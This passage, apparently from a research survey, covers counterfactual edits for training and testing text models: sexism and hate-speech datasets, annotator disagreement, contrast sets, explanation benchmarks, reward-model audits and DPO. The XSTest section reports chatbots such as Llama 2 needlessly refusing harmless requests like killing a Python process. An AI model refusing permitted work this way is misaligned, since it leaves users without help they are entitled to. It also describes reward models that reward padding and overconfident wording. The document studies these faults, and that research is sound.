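The codebook worked better for deciding whether a statement was sexist than for deciding why. The workers' majority label matched the one the psychologists had intended on 743 of the 764 scale items. Most of the 21 exceptions expressed sexism against men or "benevolent" sexism, which praises women while treating them as weak. When workers sorted 91 sexist items into the four kinds of content, at least three of the five agreed on 78 items, and their choice matched the researchers' on 63 of those. They did worst on endorsements of inequality, which they often mistook for expectations about behaviour, though there were only seven such items. An editor who misidentifies what is sexist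 about a post may change the wrong part of it.

The researchers collected some of the tweets by searching for the phrase "call me sexist, but". In a pilot study, workers were more likely to call a tweet sexist if it still contained that phrase, so the researchers removed it before the main study.

### Trained editors and hate speech

For *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) trained and supervised 20 annotators instead of using a large crowd. Over four rounds, the annotators wrote posts intended to fool a hate speech classifier, which the researchers retrained after each round. From the second round on, half of the entries were edits of the other half, and there were about 15,000 of these edits in all. The annotators wrote them without seeing the classifier's answers. Each edit had to be realistic and clearly meet the criteria for its new label, and the annotators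 had to vary their edits as much as possible. They were to change as little as they could while still meeting these requirements.

One common edit kept the hostility but replaced the target, for instance "black people" with "the local council". Another kept the group but replaced the hostility with praise, as in "It's wonderful having gay people round here". Annotators also negated attacks, or quoted and commented on them.

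The project defined hate as abuse that targets group characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion, gender or sexual orientation, but its guidelines excluded some groups, including men, white people and heterosexuals. Under this rule, an editor could make a hateful post "not hate" by changing "women" to "men" and leaving every insult in place. The rule is defensible because the project was about vulnerable and marginalised groups. But people disagree about it, and a classifier trained on such a pair would learn one side's answer with no indication that it is disputed.

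Trained annotators still disagreed about difficult posts. Krippendorff's alpha for the original posts fell from 0.815 in the second round to 0.55 in the third and 0.52 in the fourth, when annotators modelled their posts on real hateful content. Subtle or implicit hostility, which people tend to disagree about more, also rose from 15% to 24% of the hateful posts in the third round. Only one other annotator checked each edit, so there is no comparable figure for the edits.

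### Better scores, more false alarms

Both datasets contain enough edits to compare what different kinds of edits teach a classifier. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2021) divides them into two kinds. Construct-driven edits change words tied directly to the construct, the concept the dataset is meant to capture. For sexism these are gendered words, and for hate speech they are identity words, meaning group names or slurs. Construct-agnostic edits use more general techniques, such as adding a negation.

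They classified the edits with word lists, which correctly classified 89 of the 100 pairs they checked by hand. About 79% of the sexism edits changed a gendered word. Of the hate speech edits, 23% changed an identity word, 55% changed an emotional word and 16% changed a negation, and one edit could do several of these. The scheme itself depends on a view of what hate is, because replacing an insult with praise counts as construct-agnostic, although hostility is arguably more central to hate speech than the mention of a group.

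Sen and colleagues kept the training sets the same size by replacing some of the original posts with edits. On posts from a new source, the edits raised BERT's macro-F1 from 0.56 to 0.66 for sexism and from 0.63 to 0.66 for hate speech. On posts from the original source, they lowered it from 0.84 to 0.81 for sexism and from 0.98 to 0.93 for hate speech.

These averages don't show that false alarms increased. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) also tested the classifiers on posts from the new sources that contain gendered or identity words, and on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test sentences that cover common difficulties in detecting hate. The table gives BERT's false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless posts it flags, and its miss rate, which is the share of harmful posts it doesn't flag.

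| Test | False alarms, unedited training data | False alarms, with edits | Misses, unedited training data | Misses, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, new source | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Hate speech, new source | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

Training on edits reduced misses in every test but increased false alarms in three of the four. About half of the posts from the new sources are harmful, which makes the trade-off look better than it would be on a real platform, where harmful posts are rarer. If 100 out of 10,000 posts with gendered words were sexist, then at the rates in the first row, the classifier trained without edits would catch 36 of them and flag 1,584 harmless posts. The one trained with edits would catch 67 (31 more) and flag 3,663 harmless posts (about 2,080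 more). Some of those harmless posts might be by women describing sexism they had experienced. XSTest, a later benchmark, measures a similar fault in chatbots, which sometimes refuse harmless requests because they contain an alarming word.

Some of the increase in false alarms may occur only because the classifier flags posts more readily. A platform could offset this by requiring a higher score before it acts. Sen and colleagues report one pair of error rates for each model, so it isn't clear how many extra false alarms would remain if both models caught the same share of sexist posts. On hate speech from the new source, though, the posts BERT flagged were more likely to be hateful when it was trained with edits, because it then missed far fewer hateful posts.

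### What each kind of edit teaches

Edits can cause false alarms, as a simple count shows. Suppose that "women" occurs in 80 of 100 sexist posts and 20 of 100 harmless ones. A researcher replaces 50 of the harmless posts, 10 of which contain the word, with harmless edits of 50 sexist posts, 40 of which contained it before editing.

| Harmless half of the training data | Sexist posts with "women" | Harmless posts with "women" | Share that are sexist |
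|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| 50 edits that remove "women" | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| 50 edits that keep "women" | 80 | 50 | 62% |
| 25 edits of each kind | 80 | 30 | 73% |

When an editor makes a sexist post harmless by removing a word, that word becomes a stronger sign of sexism in the data. Most of the real sexism edits changed a gendered word. Samory's data contain only edits from sexist to harmless, so no edit puts a gendered word into a sexist post. Samory and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier with and without the edits. Without them, one of the strongest signs of a harmless post was "Kat", the name of the woman on television, because many tweets abused her without being sexist. With them, "Kat" dropped out of the top five signs of a harmless post, but the weight of "man" as a sign of sexism rose from 2.05 to 2.80, and "women" entered the top five signs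 of sexism at 3.19.

Edits that keep the group and remove the hostility have the opposite weakness. A classifier trained only on these could learn that any insult is hateful, even one aimed at the local council. Hate speech requires both hostility and a protected target, and each kind of edit shows that one of them is necessary. A classifier must be trained on both kinds of edit to learn that neither hostility nor a protected target is enough alone.

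This probably explains the exception in the HateCheck results. Only after training on edits did BERT correctly classify some positive statements about minorities, such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". Over half of the hate speech edits changed emotional words, so the training data contained many similar sentences. That similarity also makes HateCheck an easy test for this classifier, and false alarms still rose on the posts from the new source. Training a word-counting classifier on the same edits slightly increased its false alarm rate on HateCheck, from 0.45 to 0.50, perhaps because it can't take into account the words around an identity word.

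Sen and colleagues then trained classifiers on one kind of edit at a time, with edits making up a fifth of the data. On HateCheck, construct-driven edits caused the most false alarms for both sexism and hate speech. For hate speech, an equal mixture of construct-driven and construct-agnostic edits reduced false alarms without lowering macro-F1. Results for sexism were similar on posts from the original source. The word-counting classifier flagged 35% of harmless posts containing gendered words after training on construct-driven edits, 23% after construct-agnostic edits and 25% after the mixture. BERT's rates were closer, at 29%, 27% and 25% in the same order.

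In the 2021 study, construct-driven edits gave the best scores for detecting sexism in posts from a new source, while a mixture of edit types was best for hate speech. People wrote all of these edits. Sen and other colleagues studied machine-written ones in 2023.

### Who finds a text harmful

Editors can only remove harm they recognise. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their beliefs. Five of the posts were anti-Black, including "Where is white history month?" Participants who endorsed racist beliefs more strongly tended to rate these posts as less racist (correlation −0.57), as did more conservative participants (correlation −0.44). Black participants found the posts slightly more offensive than white participants did, but the two groups' ratings of how racist the posts were did not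 differ significantly.

A second study with 571 posts and 173 people found weaker links in the same direction, though it measured each belief with a single question. People who were more conservative, or who scored higher on racist beliefs, were also more likely to rate harmless posts in African American English as toxic. An editor with these views might "repair" a post by changing its dialect and see nothing to repair in the question about white history month. This is an inference, because the participants only rated posts and didn't edit them.

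Whether an annotator belongs to the targeted group can also matter. *ModelCitizens* (2025) finds significant differences between toxicity ratings from members of a targeted group and those from outsiders. Outsiders sometimes missed harm that members saw, and sometimes saw harm where members did not. For posts about Asian people, outsiders gave lower ratings than Asian annotators did. *Just a strange pic* (2025) finds a group difference in ratings of AI-generated images, with women giving higher average harm scores than men.

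*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed data on chatbots. The researchers recruited 123 Americans from different age and ethnic groups to judge the safety of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Every rater judged every conversation, whereas most datasets have three to five raters per item. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label.

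*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports low agreement in this dataset (an alpha of 0.24) but finds that demographic groups predict the ratings only weakly. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that moral values and individual rating habits predict safety labels better than demographics do, which fits Sap's results. A team that recruits editors of every age and ethnicity may therefore still have a narrow range of views about harm.

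People especially disagree about whether softened texts are still harmful. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), volunteers checked the safety labels of synthetic texts in several languages. They disputed the "benign" labels most, because some thought a fictional or softened scenario still had harmful intent. The study had only one or two volunteers per language, but the problem applies directly to minimal edits, which are meant to stay close to the harmful original.

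### Fixed rules or recorded disagreement

*Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, contrasts two kinds of guidelines. Under prescriptive guidelines, annotators apply one stated definition, so a single correct label makes sense. Under descriptive guidelines, annotators give their own judgments, and merging these into one label defeats the purpose. Most of the datasets combine the judgments into one label, often by simple majority, and nine exclude the disputed examples altogether. More than half include no information about who the annotators were.

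Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, make the strongest case for a fixed codebook. For each category of harm, they wrote a long document with decision rules, exceptions and worked examples; the one for harassment is over 300 lines. They gave the documents to people and to three language models from different companies, and compared how often each group of three labelled a conversation unanimously. For non-violent crime, the people disagreed in 118 of 392 conversations about whether the user had harmful intent, and the models disagreed in about 33. For harassment, the two groups' counts differed by only about two conversations.

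Models disagreed much less when given a more detailed definition. With a one-paragraph definition, pairs of models disagreed on between 2 and 66 of every 1,000 real chatbot conversations. With the full document, the leading models disagreed on fewer than 3. Berlin and Swanda think people can't keep so many rules in mind and so rely on intuition.

Berlin and Swanda work on an AI security product at Cisco, and they have not published their documents. Their results also show that rules leave some decisions open. They examined a sample of the remaining disagreements between models and found that most were ambiguous. Each model cited a different rule from the same document, and a person could choose between them only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user.

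Agreement also doesn't show that a definition is right. If a codebook leaves out a kind of harm, annotators who follow it carefully will all miss that harm. Samory and colleagues acknowledge that some of their scales are dated and may miss newer forms of sexism. A codebook moves the decision about what counts as harmful from many editors to a few authors, but it at least lets others read the rules and object to them.

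Whether disagreement is worth keeping depends on its cause. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish mistakes about the task, unclear rules and differences in values. They trained a simple model to imitate each DICES rater, using features such as whether the chatbot had changed the subject, and compared these models with a model of the experts' labels. Some raters misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, when they were supposed to judge the chatbot's answer. Others thought it was unsafe for the chatbot to change the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, a case the guidelines didn't address.

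Other differences were between groups of raters. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to consider the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. A majority vote would erase such differences, but keeping every rating would also keep those based on misunderstandings.

A good codebook can fix misunderstandings and many unclear rules, but where values differ, its writers can only choose a side. That may be enough for a filter that enforces a platform's published policy. It is less suitable for auditing whether a model harms people, because those who disagree with the codebook may be the ones harmed.

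Minimal edits make it harder to preserve disagreement among raters, because the editor's task is to flip a post's label and a disputed post has no single label. One solution would be to have several people rate both the original and the edit, and train on the share who object to each. Suppose three of five raters find one post sexist and none object to its edit, while all five find another post sexist and two still object to its edit. A majority vote would count both edits as equally successful, ignoring the two remaining objections to the second.

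Samory's team already had five ratings for each original post. They also collected 2,247 edits of about 1,300 posts. Many posts therefore had several edits that showed different ideas of what was wrong with the post. Sen and colleagues kept one randomly chosen edit per post, as Kaushik's team had done with the film reviews.

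## Contrast sets as tests of finished models

Minimal edits can also test a model that was not trained on any such edits. The editors' habits then matter less because the model could not have learned them in training, but the correct answers still depend on how the editors understood the task.

### Ten datasets in 2020

Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten datasets. For each one, they trained a model that was among the best at the time on the dataset's ordinary training examples, then tested it on both the original test set and the edited examples. The scores below are percentages, with accuracy reported for five of the datasets and related measures for the others.

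| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited examples | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM | Does a statement support a claim or oppose it? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MATRES | Which of two events came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| DROP | Questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
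| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photos? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Quoref | Who or what does a phrase refer to? | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a passage to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| UD English | Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| MC-TACO | How often or how long do things happen? | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Every score fell, most of all on DROP, by 25.7 points. The crowdworkers who wrote DROP's original questions had left patterns that a model could exploit. For example, the most common answer to a "How many" question was 2, and questions about the order of events usually followed the order of the passage. The experts reversed the order of events in some edits and added reasoning steps in others. Extra steps make a question harder for anyone, yet the model did better on those edits (67.5) than on the reordered events (47.3), so difficulty alone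 can't explain the drop.

Edited examples could still be harder than the originals, or more often mislabelled. To check this on four datasets, team members who had not written the edits answered at least 100 original questions and one edit of each.

| Dataset | People: original | People: edited | Model: original | Model: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.3 | 93.9 | 93.8 | 84.2 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 85.7 |
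| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | 70.5 | 55.4 |
| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | 47.7 | 32.5 |

People lost 0.4 to 6.8 points and the models lost 4.6 to 15.2. On Quoref the human drop is almost half the model's, so some of those edits may be harder, although a 7-point gap on about 100 questions could be chance. The check did not include DROP or MC-TACO, the two datasets with the largest drops.

### What consistency adds to accuracy

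A model's accuracy may not show whether it responds to an edit. Suppose a test has 100 pairs, and the two versions in each pair have opposite answers. A model that always gives both versions the same answer gets exactly one right in each pair, so its accuracy is 50% and its consistency, the share of pairs with both versions right, is zero. A model that gets both versions right in 50 pairs and both wrong in the other 50 also has 50% accuracy, but its consistency is 50%.

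The model for UD English, a parser that works out the grammar of a sentence, comes close to the first case. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase describes the talks. The experts changed the sentence to "They demanded talks with great urgency", where the phrase describes the demanding. The parser was right on 64.7% of the originals and 46.0% of the edits. If its errors had been independent, it would have got both sentences right in about 30% of the 150 pairs (0.647 × 0.460), but it did so in only 17.3%. It therefore got only the original right in about 47% of pairs, only the edit right in 29%, and neither right in 7%.

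The phrase has two plausible attachment points, so a parser that gets exactly one version right has attached it to the same word in both. This happened in roughly three quarters of the pairs, which means the edit did not change the attachment. Gardner's group conclude that the parser's output depends mostly on whether "demanded" or "talks" has the stronger link to "with", whatever follows "with". The same type of parser scores 95.7% on a standard test, but that score counts every word in a sentence, including the many that are easy to attach.

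On BoolQ the model's errors cluster instead. It answered 71.1% of the edited questions correctly. If its errors were independent and every set had six questions, it would have passed about one set in six, but it passed 59%. Its roughly 98 wrong answers to edited questions were all in the 29 or so sets it failed, so it seems to have understood some passages well and others badly.

Passing a contrast set doesn't show that a model has understood the task, because the set contains only a few of the possible edits. Adding an edit can make a model fail a set it had passed but can't make it pass one it had failed, so measured consistency is an upper bound on consistency across all possible edits. BERT passed 77.8% of the IMDb sets, which have one edit each, and more edits per set could only have lowered that figure or left it unchanged. Contrast sets can therefore reveal faults in a safety audit,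 but passing them doesn't show that a model has none.

### Later models

The models in these tests date from 2020 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform. Newer tests of the same kind have mostly covered mathematics and logic.

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 12 doctoral students write two edited versions of each of 279 hard competition problems, changing as little as possible but always changing the answer. The original solution method still works on one version but fails on the other. OpenAI's o1-mini solved 94.3% of the originals, 95.0% of the edits that keep the method and 78.5% of those that break it. The older GPT-4o scored 67.0%, 62.0% and 39.4%.

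A model that had only memorised the answers would fail both kinds of edit, so o1-mini was clearly doing more than recalling answers. But the edits that make the original method fail also require harder mathematics, for instance by raising the degree of a polynomial, so the drop doesn't measure inflexibility alone. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors from each of two models and estimated that 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's came from treating the new problem like the old one. One original problem is to find the probability that three people chosen from a round table of ten have consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the edited version, the three are chosen in order and the second must sit next to both the first and the third, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude sometimes reduced this to the original problem and answered 1/12.

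*RIDE* (2025) changes contest problems to make them harder. DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking's score fell from 93.3% to 83.3% on one set, a difference of three problems out of 30, but stayed at 100% on an easier set. GPT-5's score also fell.

The most recent figures on consistency itself come from *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026), which tested models in April 2026 on 350 families of logic questions. Each family has a base question and four rewordings, and a model passes only if it answers all five correctly. Templates generated the questions, and most rewordings keep the answer the same, so this is largely a test of invariance and not a human contrast set.

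| Model | Accuracy on base questions (%) | Families passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning | 96.0 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 92.9 | 86.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 |

If GPT-5.4-mini had been right 98.9% of the time on every wording, with independent errors, it would have passed about 95% of the families. Most of the shortfall comes from particular rewordings. When "if P then Q" became "if not Q then not P", the model got both the base question and the rewording right in 72.4% of cases, compared with 98.7% when the rewording changed a sentence to the passive voice.

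Reasoning removed most of these errors but introduced a new kind. GPT-5.4 with reasoning answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions about words such as "all" and "some", and Gu and Chen marked all 119 answers wrong. Excluding that category, the model passed 97.7% of the families. The paper reports no human scores, and people might also answer incorrectly when asked questions such as "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?"

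### Pairs that test for needless refusal

A chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests can mistake a harmless request for a dangerous one because of a word it contains, just as a filter can flag harmless posts because they contain the word "women". When a user asked where to buy a can of coke, Meta's Llama 2 warned that the question contained an illegal request. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote the paired questions in *XSTest* to measure how often this happens.

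XSTest has 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings or a figure of speech, such as "kill time". Others ask about violence in a video game, the definition of a crime, a historical event, or the private details of a fictional character. The researchers made minimal edits to turn these into unsafe questions, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". The test needs unsafe questions because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones alone. There are only 200 unsafe questions because some are paired with two safe ones.

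Two of the researchers read each response and judged whether the model had answered, refused, or done some of both. A system prompt is a standing instruction that a developer adds to every conversation.

| Model | Safe: full refusal (%) | Safe: partial refusal (%) | Unsafe: full refusal (%) | Unsafe: partial refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38.0 | 21.6 | 99.5 | 0.5 |
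| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14.0 | 15.6 | 97.5 | 2.5 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8 | 0.8 | 23.5 | 12.5 |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 9.6 | 9.2 | 87.5 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 97.5 | 2.0 |

The paper reports results for the safe and unsafe questions separately, but the figures allow a rough estimate of consistency if a partial refusal counts as a refusal. With its original prompt, Llama 2 refused every unsafe question at least in part, so it passed only the pairs whose safe question it answered in full, about 40%. Mistral without a safety prompt answered nearly every safe question but also most of the unsafe ones, so it passed fewer than half of the pairs. GPT-4 passed about 91%.

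Röttger and colleagues think the needless refusals come from trigger words. A model can learn to refuse any request containing "kill" if the word occurs mostly in dangerous requests during safety training. They could not check this because the developers had not published their training data, but they suggest that training on contrasting examples might help. Trigger words may not be the whole explanation. Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in games, sports or other safe contexts, even though it usually recognised the context. For example, it declined to explain how to kill someone in Call of Duty "whether in a video game or in real life", which looks more like applying an overly broad rule than misreading a word.

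Some of these refusals are also defensible. The researchers acknowledge that a developer might have a model refuse requests for fictional violence to stop people from getting real instructions by calling their request a story. For such a pair, the correct answer depends on policy, and a failure shows only that the developer and the researchers disagree.

The test has several other limits:

- With 25 questions per type, one answer moves a type's score by 4 points. GPT-4 fully refused 52% of the questions about fictional characters' private details, but a sample this small is compatible with anything from about 32% to 72%.
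- Every safe question deliberately resembles a dangerous one, so the rates do not show how often a model refuses ordinary requests. Some of the questions are also unlikely to come up, such as why white grapes should not have children.
- All the questions are short, in English and without any earlier conversation. Small changes to their wording sometimes turned a refusal into an answer or the reverse.
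- The score depends on who does the marking. A program that looked for stock phrases put GPT-4's refusal rate on safe questions at 13.2% instead of 8.4%. One of its mistakes was an answer about a dead hamster that began by saying sorry.

These results describe chatbots from 2023, and the test has influenced developers. Meta stopped recommending Llama 2's original system prompt after an early version of the paper and other criticism. Because the questions are public, developers may also have trained later models on them, which would make a good score less informative.

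### Edits as a check on explanations

Edits can also show how much a model's output depends on one part of a text, which makes them useful for checking methods that explain models. Many such methods estimate how strongly a concept, such as service quality, influences a prediction, but there is usually no correct figure to compare the estimate with.

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) consists of restaurant reviews and edited versions of them. Crowdworkers took 2,299 reviews and changed what each said about the food, service, ambiance or noise, while keeping everything else the same. They could make the opinion positive or negative, or remove it. In the paper's simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" has four stars. Editing the review to call the lobster terrible lowers the rating to two. The full dataset has 15,089 texts, each rated by five people.

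If $x$ is a review, $x'$ is its edit and $f$ is the model's output, the effect of the change on the model is

$$f(x') - f(x)$$

An explanation method has to predict this difference without seeing $x'$, and its error is the distance between the prediction and the actual difference.

The same edits can be used to compare the model with human raters. Changing the food from bad to good raised the human rating by 1.84 stars on average and a BERT model's prediction by 1.90. The same change in service raised them by 0.98 and 1.42 stars, and in ambiance by 0.93 and 1.27. Abraham and colleagues describe the two sets of effects as well aligned, but BERT appears to respond too strongly to service and, to a lesser extent, to ambiance.

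Most of the explanation methods did worse than a simple baseline, which finds a different real review with the desired combination of opinions and runs the model on it. If the original praises the food and criticises the service, for example, the baseline might use a review that criticises both. The baseline was best or tied for best on most measures of error, and only two of the six other methods matched the best result on any measure. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the baseline uses predicted labels for all four aspects and several of the other methods use none.

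The reference values are also imperfect, because the true counterfactual is what the same diner would have written after a worse meal, and a crowdworker who wasn't there has to guess. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022), which uses pairs from the dataset for training, therefore calls the edits "approximate counterfactuals". Workers achieved the intended change of opinion in 99% of cases, but many of their edits replaced a large part of the review.

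### Counterfactuals from a known process

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) objects that such a test rewards methods for imitating human editing. One family of explanation methods uses a language model to rewrite the text and then measures how the explained model's output changes. Earlier work found that these methods did very well on *CEBaB*. *LIBERTy* argues that they did so because language models and crowdworkers edit short reviews in much the same way, not because their edits reflect how the reviews came about.

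Their alternative is to generate the texts from a process that they have fully specified:

1. They draw a diagram of which concepts influence which. In the diagram for job applications, gender influences education and work experience, and these influence the candidate's quality.
2. They sample a value for each concept, using random noise for everything the diagram doesn't explain.
3. GPT-4o writes a text from these values, following a randomly chosen template and the profile of an invented author. The researchers turn off the randomness in its choice of words.
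4. To create the counterfactual, they change one concept and recalculate every concept that depends on it. They keep the noise, template and author the same, and GPT-4o writes the text again.

The last step differs from what a human editor would do. Someone asked to change the gender in a job application would probably change a name and some pronouns. In *LIBERTy*, the candidate's education and experience may change too. Such a pair measures the total effect of gender within the invented world. A minimal edit tests whether the model treats two otherwise identical candidates differently, which is often what discrimination auditors need to know. Because the two methods can answer different questions, human edits are not simply an inferior substitute for counterfactuals from a causal process.

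The benchmark covers job applications, disease detection and workplace violence against nurses, with texts of 300 to 350 words. Toker and colleagues scored each method in two ways, averaging over the five models being explained. The first score is the error in the estimated effect, where 0 is perfect. The second is the share of comparisons in which a method correctly ranks two changes by their effect, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5.

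| Explanation method | Error | Correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A language model rewrites the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Match texts by their predicted concepts (the *CEBaB* baseline) | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Match texts using a network fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |

On *LIBERTy*, rewriting by a language model ranked the changes no better than guessing, although it was a leading method on *CEBaB*. This supports the objection but doesn't prove it, because *LIBERTy* also has longer texts and more concepts, which could explain the result. The matching methods also choose from texts that GPT-4o wrote by the same process as the reference counterfactuals, so *LIBERTy* arguably rewards agreement with its own generator, just as *CEBaB* rewards agreement with human editors.

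Toker's group admit that their diagrams simplify the world, but argue that this doesn't matter because the benchmark tests explanations of a model, not theories about hiring or disease. This is a fair defence if GPT-4o expresses each concept clearly and changes little else when it rewrites the text. Human annotators found that it generally did. But a method that works on these texts may work less well on texts that people wrote.

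The pairs can also show how sensitive a model is to each concept. For job applications, GPT-4o was less sensitive to race, gender and age than the invented process would justify, which the researchers attribute to training against bias. But in the workplace violence data, GPT-4o was the most sensitive to race of the five models (0.72, compared with a true effect of 0.48).

### Audits of reward models

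Reward models are a natural target for such audits because chatbots learn to produce answers that these models score highly. A score alone does not show whether an answer scored well for its accuracy or its length. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests possible reasons by changing the answers. One language model compares two answers to the same question and proposes a behaviour that might account for the difference in score, such as dividing an explanation into steps. Another adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the behaviour does account for the difference, the lower score should rise and the higher score should fall.

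Most explanations failed this double test. For one reward model, GPT-4o's proposals passed in 35.6% of cases. Training an explainer on data showing which earlier proposals had passed raised the rate to 48.4%, the highest rate for any of the three reward models in the study.

Testing both the addition and the removal of a behaviour guards against a reward model's possible bias toward text that a language model has polished. With such a bias, the rewritten answer would score higher in both cases, so the removal would fail. Additions succeeded more often than removals in 21 of 24 comparisons, which fits a small bias of this kind, though it may also be easier to add a behaviour than to remove one.

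The researchers used 50 pairs of answers to identify six features that one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, seemed to favour without good reason. They include padding, formal language, overconfident wording and repetition of the user's own details. To reduce such biases, the researchers added these features to the worse answer in human preference data and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better one. Its score on a benchmark of superficial tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. An equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of that gain did not depend on the edits. The edits made more difference on a second bias benchmark, where they raised the score from 69.0% to 74.5%, while ordinary data raised it to 70.1%.

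Human-written pairs could separate changes that these rewrites combine. In one of the paper's examples, a model's accuracy should be about 70%. The rewrite adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" in this estimate, to illustrate how precise uncertainty can make an answer seem more credible. But nothing in the question supports that figure, so the rewrite changes the content as well as the tone. An expert could write one edit that only sounds more precise and another that adds an unsupported number. Comparing the reward model's scores for the two edits would show which change it responds to.

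People can also decide in advance how a score should change, whereas the double test shows only whether it changed as the explanation predicted. A contrast set for a reward model might contain a good answer, a padded copy with the same content, and an equally polished copy with one factual error. The padded copy should score no higher than the original, and the copy with the error should score lower. Human editors would have their own habits, as the faulty pairs in *CrowS-Pairs* show, but those habits are unlikely to match the preferences that a reward model shares with the language model rewriting its answers. A bias that appears with both kinds of edit is therefore less likely to come from the editing.

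## People's corrections of chatbot answers as training data

People usually create preference data for reward models by choosing the better of two answers, but they can also correct an answer and pair the corrected version with the original. Meta combined the two methods for its Llama 3 models in 2024. Annotators chose the better of two answers and could then edit it, so some prompts had three ranked answers: the edited one, the chosen one and the rejected one.

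### What a small correction adds

Suppose a user asks how long boiled eggs keep, and a chatbot answers, "Hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge for three weeks." An editor changes "three weeks" to "one week". The two versions differ only in the duration, so the error must have been there.

Suppose an annotator instead compares the original answer with one from another model: "Great question! Boiled eggs last a week in a sealed container, though peeled ones dry out sooner." The annotator prefers this answer because the duration is right. But it is also longer, opens in a friendly way and includes storage advice, and the label doesn't show which difference mattered.

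A simple reward model might score an answer by adding up the weights of its features, with all weights starting at zero. The first training step on a pair makes an equal-sized change to the weight of every feature that differs between the two answers. The corrected pair changes only the weight for the right duration, while the other pair raises four weights equally, three of them unrelated to the fault.

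More pairs can separate the features, but only if the irrelevant ones vary independently of quality. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, divide the difference between a better and a worse answer into three parts:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

Here $Y_p$ is the behaviour people actually prefer, and $Y_n$ is random variation in wording, which averages out over enough data. $Y_s$ consists of shallow features that happen to accompany the better answers, such as particular words, and more data of the same kind doesn't remove it. A correction limited to the fault should contain little of $Y_n$ or $Y_s$, but it can still contain the editors' habits, such as inserting negations in the NLI edits.

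### Where the edited words enter the loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way to train a chatbot on pairs without a separate reward model. For a prompt $x$, a better answer $y_w$ and a worse answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

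The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the chatbot gives answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the chatbot made before this training. The loss falls when the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one.

The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens (words or parts of words), each predicted from the tokens before it. Both versions of the egg answer begin "Hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge for", so these words contribute the same amount to both and cancel in the subtraction. The remaining difference comes mainly from "one week" versus "three weeks". Words after a correction are the same in both versions but follow different text, so they cancel only approximately, while almost nothing cancels between two unrelated answers.

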